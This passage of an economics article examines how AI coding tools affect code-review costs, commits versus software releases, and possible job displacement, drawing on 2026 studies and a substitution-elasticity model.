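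Other evidence on checking costs is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found longer reviews but no extra rounds. A survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI reviewers remove the difficulty of handling large amounts of code.

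An employer can also lower the cost of checking by checking less. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside reviews or comments. Setting c to zero in the switching rule makes AI look cheaper, but the employer pays later for any missed faults. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would not detect code that works now and is hard to maintain.

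The study did not measure employment, so it can't show whether AI displaced anyone. If total pull requests tripled while the number per person doubled, about 50% more people must have been submitting them, which suggests that the company had not shrunk its workforce. Some of the additional people may have been managers who rarely wrote code before. The setting was also unusually favourable, with generous budgets and many new projects, and developers chose when to adopt AI.

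### More code and not much more software

Software companies earn money from finished products, and these have increased much less than code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

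Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install). Developers using agents that work alongside them produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weight on the two, an illustrative choice, this gives

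output = (½ × AI work^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI work rises 2.8-fold, matching the increase in commits, and human work stays the same, output rises by 24% and an extra hour of human work becomes about 2.4 times as valuable. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%. Cheaper code can therefore increase demand for people who review and release it, until AI can do that work acceptably too.

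Counting code can be a misleading way to measure displacement, as the same figures show. With a 180% gain in commits, a company could produce as many commits as before with 64% fewer developers, but with a 30% gain in releases, it could cut at most 23% of them and still release as much software. It might also cut none and release more software instead, if customers want it.

So far there is little sign that demand for software is growing with supply. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If demand stays flat, companies have more reason to use higher productivity to shrink their teams. But the marketplaces leave out most of the software that businesses buy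 or write for themselves, where much of the work is, and the study tracked developers' output but not their jobs.
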